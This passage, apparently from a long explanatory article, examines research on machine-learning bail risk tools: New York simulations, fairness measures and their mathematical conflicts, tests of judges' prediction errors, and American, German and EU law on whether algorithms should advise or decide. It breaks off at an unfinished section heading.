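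To guide the choice of a warning threshold, the team looked at the defendants whom stricter judges jailed and more lenient ones released. They took the 25th percentile of these defendants' predicted risk in each leniency band, which gave four thresholds from 30.7% to 39.7%. According to the working paper, a threshold of 39.7% would result in jailing another 2.9 of every 100 defendants and prevent 11.8% of missed court dates. A threshold of 30.7% would result in jailing another 6.7 and prevent 23.4%. About 11.3 of every 100 defendants missed court under the judges' own decisions, so the lower threshold would prevent about 2.7 absences by jailing 6.7 more people, around four of whom would have returned to court.

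The second policy, re-ranking, was the "auto-pilot". The tool would propose every decision, and the judge could take over at any time. The tool would rank defendants by predicted risk and propose releasing them, starting with the lowest risk, until it reached a chosen release rate.

Of every 1,000 defendants in the working paper's data, judges jailed 264, and 113 of the 736 they released missed court. If judges still jailed 264 people but chose them by predicted risk, about 85 would miss court. Or they could jail only about 153 people and still have 113 miss court. They could also get part of each gain, but not both in full.

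Kleinberg and colleagues compared re-ranking with each of the 25 busiest judges in their test data, and it did better than every one of them, so the gains do not depend on a few unusually bad judges. Much of the gain was also possible without machine learning. The team's model gained 25% more than a logistic regression would have, so the older method would have delivered about four fifths of the improvement.

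### What would the jailed defendants have done?

Re-ranking would release some people whom judges had jailed, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues imputed these outcomes by assuming that each of these defendants would have missed court as often as released defendants with similar records. To avoid overstating the algorithm's performance, they estimated these rates from cases they had not used to train it.

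Imputation goes wrong if judges based their decisions on good reasons that aren't in the file. In the gang tattoo example, imputation would apply the released group's 10% rate to the 20 jailed defendants and predict two missed court dates, when there would be 12.

Kleinberg and colleagues replied that imputation affects only the estimates for people the algorithm would release, and that most of the gain comes from the people it would jail. They separated the two effects by treating re-ranking as a series of swaps that keeps the number in jail the same. Each swap jails the riskiest released defendant and releases the least risky jailed one. Towards the end of the series, the algorithm was even releasing people of above-average risk, because the gain from jailing others in exchange was still so large.

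Kleinberg and colleagues also calculated how much of the gain would survive if the jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested. Suppose 100 defendants each have a predicted risk of 20%. Judges release 70 of them on average, and the most lenient judges release 80. Re-ranking might release all 100, which is 30 more than judges do on average. The people released by the most lenient judges missed court about as often as predicted, which suggests that two of the first ten extra people released would miss court.

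No judge's cases show how the other 20 would behave. At the predicted risk, four of them would miss court. At double the predicted risk, eight would. The worst case is that all 20 would, which means the most lenient judges never jailed anyone who would have come back. The working paper gives the results of applying such assumptions to the whole range of risk:

| Assumed risk of defendants whom even the most lenient judges would jail | Fall in missed court dates, same number jailed | Fall in jailing, same number of missed court dates |
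|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 24.7% | 41.9% |
| 1.5 times the prediction | 23.0% | 38.4% |
| Twice the prediction | 21.2% | 34.9% |
| Three times the prediction | 18.4% | 29.4% |
| Certain to miss court | 14.4% | 18.5% |

The worst case leaves 58.3% of the gain in court attendance and 44.2% of the reduction in jailing, which shrinks more because it depends more on releasing people. The truth is very unlikely to be near the worst case. The same lenient judges released many people who were obviously risky on paper and then missed court, so they almost certainly made mistakes about the people they jailed too. The evidence for a sizeable gain is therefore good, but the 41.9% reduction in jailing is less secure than the 24.7% gain in court attendance.

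Even the bottom row depends on an assumption about bail. Some of the defendants counted as released had posted money that they would lose if they missed court. When Kleinberg and colleagues used these defendants' behaviour to estimate what jailed defendants would do if released, they assumed that a court could set bail terms that the jailed defendants could meet and that would bring them back just as reliably. This may not hold for someone too poor to post anything, although most released defendants in New York had posted no bail either.

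### Would fewer missed court dates mean more violence?

If New York judges were also trying to prevent violence without saying so, an algorithm that predicts only missed court dates could look better than the judges while releasing more dangerous people.

In the data, the two risks tend to go together. Among released defendants, the 1% with the highest predicted risk of missing court were also arrested for a new crime 62.7% of the time, compared with 25.9% for released defendants overall. They were arrested for murder, rape or robbery 4.8% of the time, compared with 1.9%. Re-ranking by the risk of missing court would therefore reduce violence too. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained versions of the algorithm to predict other outcomes. The working paper reports these reductions, all with the same number of people in jail:

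| What the algorithm predicts | Missed court dates | Any new arrest | Arrest for violent crime | Arrest for murder, rape or robbery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court dates | 24.7% | 11.1% | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Any new arrest | 15.0% | 17.7% | 30.9% | 40.9% |
| Murder, rape or robbery | 3.4% | 8.4% | 42.8% | 57.3% |
| Missed court or any new arrest | 19.5% | 17.0% | 27.5% | 35.1% |

Every version of the algorithm does better than the judges on all four outcomes, so it would have served a judge better whatever weight they gave each one. But the size of each gain depends heavily on the version. An algorithm aimed at the most serious violence would more than halve it, from about 1.4% of defendants to 0.6%, but would barely improve court attendance.

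The figures for violence are less certain than those for missed court dates. Both depend on estimating what jailed defendants would have done if released, but the working paper's worst-case bound covers only missed court dates. What a judge knows beyond the file may matter most with violence, for instance if a victim has described a threat. Kleinberg and colleagues also acknowledged that jailing one person may not prevent a crime if somebody else takes their place. That problem doesn't arise with missed court dates.

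Judges may have other aims that the data cannot capture, such as keeping a parent at home. The team had only indirect evidence on this, from an experiment in Philadelphia in which judges who received risk-based guidelines changed their decisions. They reasoned that judges who were already balancing all their aims well would have ignored the guidelines. The evidence is suggestive, but judges might also change their decisions out of deference to an official document.

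### Would the gains come at the expense of Black defendants?

By the time of the study, critics had warned that risk tools would worsen racial disparities, and the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt expected them to do so significantly. An algorithm that leaves out race can still worsen these disparities, because the criminal record and other inputs can be correlated with race.

Kleinberg and colleagues compared the people the algorithm would jail with those judges had jailed. They also tested versions that limit the number of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail. These versions rank defendants by risk within each group and jail the riskiest first, but stop jailing members of a group once it reaches its limit. In the working paper's data, 48.8% of all defendants were Black and 33.2% were Hispanic.

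| Release rule | Fall in missed court dates | Black share of those jailed | Hispanic share of those jailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' decisions | – | 57.3% | 31.6% |
| Re-ranking, no limits | 24.7% | 59.8% | 30.2% |
| Same shares as under the judges | 24.6% | 57.3% | 31.6% |
| Same shares as among all defendants | 23.0% | 48.8% | 33.2% |
| The lower of those two shares for each group | 22.7% | 48.8% | 31.6% |

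Without limits on the racial makeup of those jailed, the algorithm would jail slightly more Black defendants than the judges did. Removing that increase takes away almost none of the gain, and even jailing each group in proportion to its share of defendants gives up less than two percentage points of it. The losses are small because many defendants near the cut-off have similar risks, so jailing one rather than another makes little difference.

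Matching racial shares of the jail population is only one measure of fairness, and measures can conflict. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) asked whether an algorithm treats Black and white defendants alike when they would behave alike if released. Following Kleinberg and colleagues' approach, they trained boosted decision trees on New York cases from the same five years. The model predicted any pretrial misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) and did not use race.

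The selective labels problem arises here too, since nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers avoided this problem by estimating a few averages. For each of 268 judges, they plotted the share of defendants released against the share of those released who committed misconduct. They extended the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone, and estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would then commit misconduct. They used the same method to estimate how often the algorithm would recommend releasing someone who would go on to commit misconduct.

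Their measure of discrimination, Δ, combines two gaps in how often the algorithm recommends release:

Δ = (T_white − T_Black)(1 − μ) + (F_white − F_Black)μ

T is the share of defendants the algorithm recommends releasing among those who would commit no misconduct. F is the same share among those who would commit misconduct, and μ is the overall misconduct rate. Both gaps are zero if the algorithm gives the same treatment to people who would behave alike.

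With the release rate set at the judges' 73%, Arnold and colleagues found that Δ was about 8 percentage points in favour of white defendants. Most of it came from the second gap. They estimate that, among defendants who would commit misconduct, the algorithm would release about 65% of those who are white but only about 49% of those who are Black. The gap among defendants who would not commit misconduct was small, so the algorithm's bias, by this measure, is largely leniency towards risky white defendants. A simpler regression modelled on a widely used pretrial tool had a Δ of 6.7 points, so the problem is not limited to machine learning.

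This result is consistent with the table above, because an algorithm can jail Black defendants in almost the same proportion as judges do and still favour white defendants who pose the same risk. But it means that a rule can pass Kleinberg and colleagues' test and fail another reasonable one. The estimate also relies on extending a trend, since no judge releases everyone. Three ways of drawing the trend gave estimates between 7.9 and 8.6 points.

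In a later paper, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, traced such gaps to the algorithm's inputs and worked out how to remove them. They used linear models, which add up weighted facts much as most deployed tools do. In such a model, the gap in risk scores between Black and white defendants who would behave alike is

Δ = Σ Γₖβₖ

Here βₖ is the weight on fact k, and Γₖ is the average difference in that fact between Black and white defendants who would behave alike. For example, 30% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct might have a felony conviction, perhaps because police and prosecutors treated them differently in the past. If a conviction adds 15 points to the risk score, this input alone makes Black defendants' scores 1.5 points higher on average. The remedy is to subtract the excess,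 here 0.1, from every Black defendant's conviction entry before fitting the model.

In the September 2024 version of the paper, Arnold and colleagues found that a conventional linear model gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Their corrected model removed this gap and reduced the mean squared error of the predictions by 12.1%. They called this a "free lunch", but the improvement in accuracy came from a separate correction for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, which on its own reduced the error by about 12.5%. Removing the racial gap then made the predictions slightly less accurate. The gain in accuracy is an estimate that depends on the extended trend.

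Both remedies require a court to use race openly, either to set limits for each group or to adjust the inputs. Arnold and colleagues note that this could expose the court to a claim of unequal treatment under American law, while leaving the inputs alone could expose it to a claim that the tool has an unequal effect. The simulations show that rules can be fair by these measures with little loss of court attendance or accuracy, but they leave open whether a court could lawfully adopt such rules.

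### Beyond New York in 2008–2013

To check whether their New York City results depended on unusual judges or defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the analysis with 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. Most of these counties let judges consider public safety, so the team counted both missed court dates and new arrests. They also required the algorithm to release the same share of defendants as the judges did in each county and year. Otherwise, it could have improved its results by releasing more defendants in low-crime counties and jailing more elsewhere.

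According to the working paper, re-ranking could cut this broader measure of crime by 18.8% with the same number in jail, or cut jailing by 24.5% with the same amount of crime. Judges had released 52.5% of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 76.6% of those released missed court or were arrested again. The pattern was evidently not limited to New York.

The national result has weaker support. The dataset does not identify judges, so the team could not compare lenient judges with strict ones or use the lenient judges' cases to limit the error from wrong imputations. If judges in these counties had good private information about the people they jailed, the 24.5% in particular could be much too high. The counties came from the 75 most populous, so the result is also weak evidence about rural courts, where a judge may know the defendant.

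In New York, the team checked whether a shortage of jail space had limited the judges. A judge might release risky defendants when the jail is full but detain them when it has room. An algorithm that spreads its detentions evenly over the five years would not face that problem. When the team made the algorithm match the judges' release rate in each borough and three-month period, the share of defendants missing court rose only from 8.5% to 8.6%. This test does not account for shortages lasting only a few days. To check whether the algorithm's predictions went out of date, the team also trained it on cases up to 2012 and tested it on cases from early 2013. The gains were, if anything, slightly larger.

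A few months is a short test, and New York has since changed its bail law. Later studies by Arnold and colleagues and by the economist Ashesh Rambachan use cases from the same city and the same five years as the original study, so they can show whether Kleinberg and colleagues analysed those cases well, but not whether today's judges make the same mistakes.

### How many judges make mistakes that nothing could excuse?

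The comparison of strict and lenient judges treats judges as a group. Rambachan pointed out that it therefore relies on several assumptions, including that judges share the same priorities and have equally good private information. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) tested judges one at a time, asking whether any set of priorities, combined with any private information, could explain each judge's decisions.

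Without limits on what a judge may care about, any set of decisions could be consistent with accurate prediction, since the judge might have a special reason to want any particular defendant in jail. Rambachan therefore assumed that only a few facts could affect how much a judge minded jailing someone. In one version these were race and age, and in another, race and whether the charge was a felony. Everything else, such as past missed court dates, could matter only as a clue to risk. Among defendants who match on the chosen facts, a judge who predicts accurately should never jail a safer group while releasing a riskier one.

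The jailed defendants' risk is again hard to know, but the lenient judges' cases provide an upper limit. Suppose a strict judge hears 100 defendants with low predicted risk, jails 20 and releases 80, of whom six miss court. A lenient judge hears 100 similar defendants and releases 95, of whom eight miss court. Even if the five jailed by the lenient judge would all have missed court, the total would be 13. Because the two groups are similar, the same limit applies to the strict judge's defendants. Six of those the strict judge released missed court, so at most seven of the 20 in jail, or 35%, would have done so. If 45% of the high-risk defendants whom the strict judge releases miss court, the judge has jailed a safer group and released a riskier one, and nothing the judge noticed in the courtroom can justify both decisions.

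Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 busiest judges, who had heard 243,118 cases. About half failed. With so many tests, a few judges would fail by chance. When the researchers corrected for this, the number fell to between five and eight (20% to 32%), depending on which facts could affect the judge's priorities. When they counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, at least 64% of the judges failed.

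These figures are minimums, because the test doesn't count a judge as misjudging risk if any conceivable private information could explain the decisions, whether or not the judge had it. This is why Rambachan found errors by only some of his judges, while Kleinberg and colleagues found that re-ranking beat all 25 of their busiest judges. Rambachan's test requires stronger evidence of error, but it can still be unfair if it leaves out something a judge cares about. A judge whose priorities depend on something outside the data, such as a defendant's children, could fail it without having misjudged any risk.

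The mistakes were concentrated among defendants with the highest and lowest predicted risk. For every judge who failed the test, the clearest violation involved defendants in the top or bottom fifth. Judges distinguished too little between these two groups, jailing some of the safest people and releasing some of the riskiest. When Rambachan and Ludwig limited the test to defendants in the middle of the range, every judge passed.

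This pattern affects how many decisions an algorithm should take over. In an October 2022 draft of the article, Rambachan compared two ways of replacing the judges who made mistakes, scoring each by a weighted average of missed court dates and detentions. Because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done, he compared the worst results consistent with the data. Replacing judges only at the extremes never worsened the score and improved it by up to 20%. Replacing them in every case sometimes improved the score and sometimes worsened it by as much as 25%.

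The effect of replacing judges entirely with an algorithm depended on how harmful it is to jail someone who would have returned to court. Rambachan and Ludwig found no improvement, or a loss, when they set the relative harm of such a detention between 0.3 and 0.8. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan wrote in the published article that full replacement "has ambiguous effects that depend on the policy maker's objective". One likely reason is that some judges know something useful about defendants in the middle of the range of predicted risk, and that knowledge would be lost if an algorithm replaced them.

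A lower score here means that the algorithm's worst plausible result was worse than the judges' worst plausible result. This does not prove that full replacement would do harm, but it is a reason not to treat Kleinberg and colleagues' estimates as a case for handing over every decision. The evidence that judges make errors is strongest for the safest and riskiest defendants, and these are also the cases where following an algorithm is most likely to help.

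### What if judges do not follow the tool?

All these simulations assume that everyone does what the algorithm recommends. Kleinberg and colleagues used this assumption as a base case because they could not tell from their data how judges would respond to advice. They expected courts to use such a tool as an aid, and wrote that only pilot experiments could reveal its actual effects. Rambachan and Ludwig likewise called their comparison a thought exercise, since judges would still make the final decisions.

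The real gain could be larger than the simulated one if judges overruled the tool mainly when they had useful information that the tool lacked. It could also be much smaller. If judges followed the ranking in a random half of cases and decided the rest as before, missed court dates would fall by roughly 12%, about half the simulated gain.

However, judges are unlikely to ignore advice at random, and the result could be very different if they follow one kind of recommendation more than the other. The 24.7% figure comes from pairing decisions to jail risky defendants with decisions to release safer ones. A judge who accepted only the recommendations to jail would prevent more missed court dates but put more people in jail, while accepting only the recommendations to release would have the opposite effects.

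## Should the algorithm advise or decide?

In a footnote to the 2017 working paper on their bail study, Kleinberg and colleagues wrote that their estimates were "not meant to suggest a policy in which algorithms actually make these decisions", and that in practice courts would surely use such tools as decision aids. But they also concluded that whatever judges notice beyond the file mostly adds noise to their decisions. If so, when judges overrule the tool, they might mostly replace good recommendations with worse decisions.

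People who want the algorithm to advise rather than decide usually give four reasons: the judge may know something the algorithm does not, release involves values as well as forecasts, the court owes the defendant a hearing before someone accountable, and many algorithms are poor.

### What the judge knows

If a defendant missed a hearing last year because he was in hospital, a tool that counts missed court dates will rate him as riskier, but a judge who hears the explanation can discount the absence. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021), by two of the bail study's co-authors, describes the algorithm's dataset as "longer", because it covers far more cases than one judge could remember, and the judge's as "wider", because it includes more facts about the person in court.

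Ludwig and Mullainathan use the term "override problem" for the question of when a judge should depart from the tool's advice. They describe two extremes. If the judge always draws the right conclusion from facts the tool lacks, the judge is right whenever the two disagree, and the tool would have agreed if it had included those facts. If the judge always draws the wrong conclusion from them, the tool is right in every disagreement, even though it uses less information.

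The New York evidence points towards the second extreme, but it comes from judges who had only a simple checklist. A better score might help judges use the extra facts well, because it would already account for the defendant's record and they could concentrate on what it leaves out. It might also lead them to count the same fact twice, for example by raising their estimate of the risk because of missed court dates that had already raised the score.

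Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a 2020 medical study by Tschandl and colleagues, who tried several ways of presenting an algorithm's output and found a combination of doctor and algorithm that diagnosed patients better than either alone. Ludwig and Mullainathan saw no similar progress in criminal justice. A lack of feedback may partly explain the difference. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) point out in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* that judges learn only occasionally whether they were right to release someone, and less often whether they were right to jail someone.

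### Who chooses how much risk is too much?

Even with a forecast, someone has to decide how much risk justifies jail. According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, sometimes the people who build a tool set the thresholds on their own, sometimes a government agency does, and sometimes they work together. A judge who simply accepts the tool's recommendation also accepts the thresholds they chose.

This is a good reason to keep a judge involved in sentencing, which has many aims besides preventing crime. It is a weaker reason in bail decisions, where the law allows fewer aims and Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm did better than New York judges on every measured outcome. But no dataset includes everything a judge might reasonably care about, such as who will look after a defendant's children.

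Leaving the values to judges also has a drawback, because each judge then sets their own threshold and seldom has to say what it is. A public body could instead set one threshold openly and change it later. New York City did this for a tool that its courts began using in November 2019. A research centre at Ludwig and Mullainathan's university helped to build the tool, and the city government chose the release thresholds by estimating how far the release rate could rise without more defendants missing court. Ludwig and Mullainathan write that algorithms come with "equity knobs", which policymakers can adjust to suit a particular idea of fairness. But ideas of fairness can conflict, and adjusting the algorithm does not remove the conflict.

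### Why a tool cannot be fair in every sense

Imagine two groups of 100 defendants each. If all were released, 50 people in group A and 20 in group B would commit pretrial misconduct. A tool labels each person either high-risk, with a 60% chance of misconduct, or low-risk, with a 10% chance. It is perfectly calibrated, so these percentages are correct in both groups.

That is enough to work out how many people get each label. If h people in group A are high-risk, then

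0.6h + 0.1(100 − h) = 50

so h = 80. With 20 on the right-hand side instead of 50, h is 20 for group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, would commit misconduct | 48 | 12 |
| High-risk, would not | 32 | 8 |
| Low-risk, would commit misconduct | 2 | 8 |
| Low-risk, would not | 18 | 72 |
| **False positive rate** | **32 of 50 = 64%** | **8 of 80 = 10%** |
| **False negative rate** | **2 of 50 = 4%** | **8 of 20 = 40%** |

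The false positive rate, the share of people labelled high-risk among those who would not commit misconduct, is more than six times as high in group A as in group B. The tool also misses 40% of the people in group B who would commit misconduct, compared with 4% in group A. Yet people labelled high-risk are equally likely to commit misconduct in both groups.

A dispute of this kind began in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones, meaning that among people who had not gone on to reoffend, it had more often rated the Black defendants as likely to. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. As the example shows, both claims can be true of the same tool, because ProPublica was comparing people who had behaved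 alike and the company was comparing people with the same score.

Later that year Kleinberg, Mullainathan and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan proved that no clever design can avoid the conflict. The core of the proof is short. Let p be a group's base rate of misconduct, x the average predicted risk among its members who would behave well, and y the average among those who would not. If the tool is calibrated, the average predicted risk for the whole group must equal its base rate:

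(1 − p)x + py = p

This can be rearranged as

x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

Now suppose the tool also treats people who would behave alike in the same way, so that x and y are the same in both groups. The left-hand side is then the same for both groups, but the right-hand side is not, because the base rates differ. The only exception is a tool that never makes a mistake, for which x is 0 and y is 1, and the division no longer works because 1 − y is zero. In the example, x is 0.42 in group A and 0.15 in group B, and y is 0.58 in group A and 0.40 in group B.

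The proof concerns average predicted risks, but Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, proved a similar result in 2017 for tools that divide people into high and low risk. If an imperfect tool's high-risk label is equally reliable for two groups with different base rates, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The measure of discrimination that Arnold and colleagues used in New York combines the gaps in both rates. They estimated a higher base rate for Black defendants than for white ones, so such a tool could not bring both gaps to zero.

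A court could equalise the false positive rates in the example by jailing only 12 or 13 of the 80 high-risk people in group A, which would bring that group's rate down to 10%. But it would still jail all 20 high-risk people in group B, who pose the same 60% risk. They could fairly object to that, just as the 32 well-behaved people in group A could object to the original labels.

Base rates may also be wrong. Ludwig and Mullainathan imagine a city where half of all arrests of minority residents are false, but none of the arrests of white residents are. A tool that counts arrests without information about race will treat every arrest as equally strong evidence. A missed court date is harder to record falsely, which is one advantage of predicting failure to appear.

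None of this is a reason to prefer judges to algorithms. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that the theorem applies to human predictions too, so a judge whose forecasts were equally well calibrated for both groups would face the same conflict. Replacing a judge with a tool makes the choice between these kinds of fairness visible, but someone accountable still has to make that choice.

### A hearing and a reason

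The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, and the Fifth and Fourteenth guarantee due process. Ludwig and Mullainathan worry that risk tools strain these protections. The makers of many tools keep secret how the tools work, so a defence lawyer cannot challenge the score. They write that when a court detains someone partly because of an algorithm, "it's a complicated black box" is not an acceptable reason.

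Secrecy is a strong objection to a tool, whether it advises judges or decides for them. If a judge relies on a score that nobody can explain, the defendant is hardly better off because a person signed the order. Not every tool has this problem. A lawyer with the scoring manual can recalculate a PSA score in minutes. Ludwig and Mullainathan's New York tool used machine learning to find its weights, but courts see a simple weighted sum.

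Judges can explain their decisions, but their explanations are not always informative. In a 1978 experiment that Ludwig and Mullainathan describe, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. People agreed more often when given a reason, but "because I need to make copies" worked as well as a real one. Similarly, a judge who says "because of the nature of the charge" may satisfy a courtroom without revealing what drove the decision, which even the judge may not know.

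A hearing also lets the defendant respond, which is useful regardless of the judge's self-knowledge. Someone who missed court because he was in hospital can produce a letter to prove it, and a higher court can check whether the judge's stated reason is one the law allows. Neither is possible with a formula unless a person has the power to depart from it. This is probably the best argument against letting a tool order detention by itself, though it does not show that judges should have full discretion in every case.

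### American and German law

The best-known American ruling on risk scores concerns sentencing. Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in 2013 over a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. According to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016), he pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and no contest to stealing a car. The judge who sentenced him had a COMPAS report, and Loomis argued that using it violated his right to due process.

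Loomis lost his case in the Wisconsin Supreme Court, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The court let judges consider COMPAS risk scores as one factor among many. Two justices wrote separate concurring opinions, and none dissented. Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* explains that judges may use a score to help decide who is eligible for a programme outside prison or what the terms of probation should be, but not to justify a longer or shorter sentence. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley called risk tools "a poor fit" for determining the length of a sentence.

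The court also required warnings to judges that the company keeps COMPAS's method secret, that nobody had validated the tool in Wisconsin, and that some studies question whether it rates too many Black offenders as high-risk. The ruling cited ProPublica's investigation, according to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016).

These warnings make sense only if judges can act on them. A judge who reads that scores may be too high for Black offenders doesn't learn how much too high, or whether the score of the defendant in court is affected. Judges may respond differently, some by ignoring the score and others by ignoring the warning. The ruling binds courts only in Wisconsin and does not directly govern bail, but its approach of allowing the tool, listing its faults and trusting the judge to make allowances has become familiar.

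Grgić-Hlača and colleagues go further and state that fully delegating bail decisions to a machine would be illegal. For the United States, they cite section 3145 of title 18 of the federal code, which lets a defendant ask the court with jurisdiction over the offence to review a detention order. This only partly supports their conclusion. A right to review ensures that a judge can eventually look at the case, but it does not require a judge to make the first decision. The section also covers only federal cases, and state courts handle most arrests.

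Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' German example is stronger. Article 101 of Germany's constitution guarantees a person's right to their lawful judge, meaning the judge whom the law has assigned in advance. They read it as a right to be heard by a competent judge, which would rule out replacing the judge with a formula but would still allow the judge to consult one.

### The European Union's rules

The EU favors advice in its AI Act. According to the text published by the Council of the EU (2024), AI can support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". This sentence comes from a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles.

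The European Commission's *AI Act* lists predicting whether an individual will commit a crime among the practices banned since February 2025, but the ban covers only predictions based solely on profiling a person or assessing their personality. The Commission's *Law Enforcement* treats detention on suspicion of an offence as a verifiable fact that takes a prediction outside the ban. Tools that criminal courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending are therefore lawful but "high-risk", a category with extra duties. The Commission's examples concern reoffending, so it is less clear how the Act would classify a tool that predicted only missed court dates, as Kleinberg and colleagues' main model did. A points checklist might not count as AI.

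Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises them, human involvement does not change a tool's risk category, so a court could not avoid the high-risk rules by describing its tool as advice. The Commission presented the draft in May 2026, and even the final version will not be binding, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard or reverse it. These people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match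 before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for risk scores.

Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between a system's provider and the organisation that uses it. The provider must make it possible for users to be aware of the bias. But a judge can know about the bias and still be affected by it, and Article 14 does not require anyone to measure whether judges overrule a tool when they should.

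None of these oversight duties applies yet. They will apply to high-risk systems in areas such as policing and justice from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The EU delayed the duties partly because the technical standards were not ready. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date.

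### Can a judge rescue a bad tool?

Ludwig and Mullainathan blame most failures of risk tools on shoddy construction. Builders train the tools on released defendants without allowing for the selective labels problem, or leave out outcomes that judges care about. Some builders also address the wrong question. Agencies often allocate social programmes to people in the justice system by their predicted risk of crime, but that risk doesn't show who would benefit, which is what the agencies need to know.

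Risk-assessment tools are often mediocre at prediction. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a 2013 review of 19 tools used in American prisons and other correctional settings, which rated them "moderate at best". They also report that in Kentucky, Black and white defendants with the same score on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) went on to offend at somewhat different rates. The error favoured white defendants at some scores and Black defendants at others.

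Ludwig and Mullainathan think such tools survive because no one has to prove that they work. A company that sells a tool knows more about it than the court that buys it, and few tools get a proper evaluation before courts start using them. The US government requires the maker of a new medicine to run randomised trials, but had no similar rule for algorithms when they wrote.

A bad tool is safer as an adviser only if the judge can tell that it is bad and ignore it. Poor calibration shows up across thousands of cases, but a judge sees one score at a time and rarely learns what happened next. An analyst with the court's records could find the fault much more easily.

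Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, uses this to argue more broadly against relying on human oversight. He argues that people are generally unable to do what oversight rules expect of them, such as spot a tool's errors and correct its biases. In his view, legally requiring human oversight can then make matters worse, because it reassures the public and helps an agency adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend, while the tool's flaws still affect the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official who failed to intervene instead of the people who chose the tool. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that any human oversight they propose will work.

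In a paper on human oversight, the EU's data protection supervisor similarly warned that merely adding a human does not ensure better outcomes and is unlikely to stop a system from harming people (EDPS, 2025). It also said that adding a human should not be a way to deflect accountability. Both *Loomis* and Article 14 are open to this criticism, since each gives a person the means to correct the tool without establishing that people do so.

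Green concludes that a court should not use a tool whose safety depends on corrections that nobody has shown judges can make. His argument is sometimes mistaken for a case for automation, but if judges cannot correct a flawed tool, removing the judge leaves the flaws in place and takes away the hearing too. His critique has less force for a tool that has passed careful testing, and the question then becomes whether judges improve on it.

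### The case for letting the tool decide

Supporters of automation can point to older psychological studies in which formulas often beat experts, and to a study of judges' own forecasts cited by Ludwig and Mullainathan. In 1977 and 1978, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded how likely they thought 960 defendants were to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between their forecasts and what the defendants had done was about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

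If about half of the defendants reoffended and the judges' forecasts followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.61, only a little below the range that reviewers have found for pretrial tools. The comparison is rough, because the judges were forecasting reoffending over two decades, while pretrial tools forecast misconduct over a few months. Still, judges seem to have some ability to forecast, and an ordinary tool seems to have somewhat more. If a judge overrules a more accurate tool without having useful extra information, some of the gain from the tool is lost.

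Overrides can also undo a tool's effects on racial disparities. The old checklist in New York recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants. According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, the tool introduced in 2019 recommended it for 83.9% and 83.5% respectively, but judges' decisions then opened a gap of three percentage points in favour of white defendants. Both researchers have an interest in the tool's reputation. The figures also don't show that the judges were wrong, since the groups may have differed in ways that the tool did not capture.

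Judges are also inconsistent, both with one another and from day to day, which is unjust even when it causes no extra crime. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite research which found that Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after Louisiana State University's football team lost unexpectedly. The effect was larger among judges who had studied there.

An automated system would stop people with the same record from being treated differently because they came before different judges. Advice removes only some of these differences, and might add new ones if some judges follow the tool closely and others ignore it. But consistent treatment can be unfair, as when a system jails two people with the same score although one of them missed court because he was in hospital. Automation would also leave differences between places, since one county may set a stricter threshold than another.

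Ludwig and Mullainathan conclude that it is "easier to improve fragile algorithms than fallible decision-makers". Researchers can test a tool for discrimination by running the same case through it twice with one fact changed, and a city can alter the tool's weights overnight. To detect discrimination by employers, researchers have had to send out many fictitious job applications, and Ludwig and Mullainathan note that two decades of publicity about the results have changed little. Even so, they reject the idea that judges should follow a tool as often as possible, because that would discard whatever the judges know.

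### Automating some decisions

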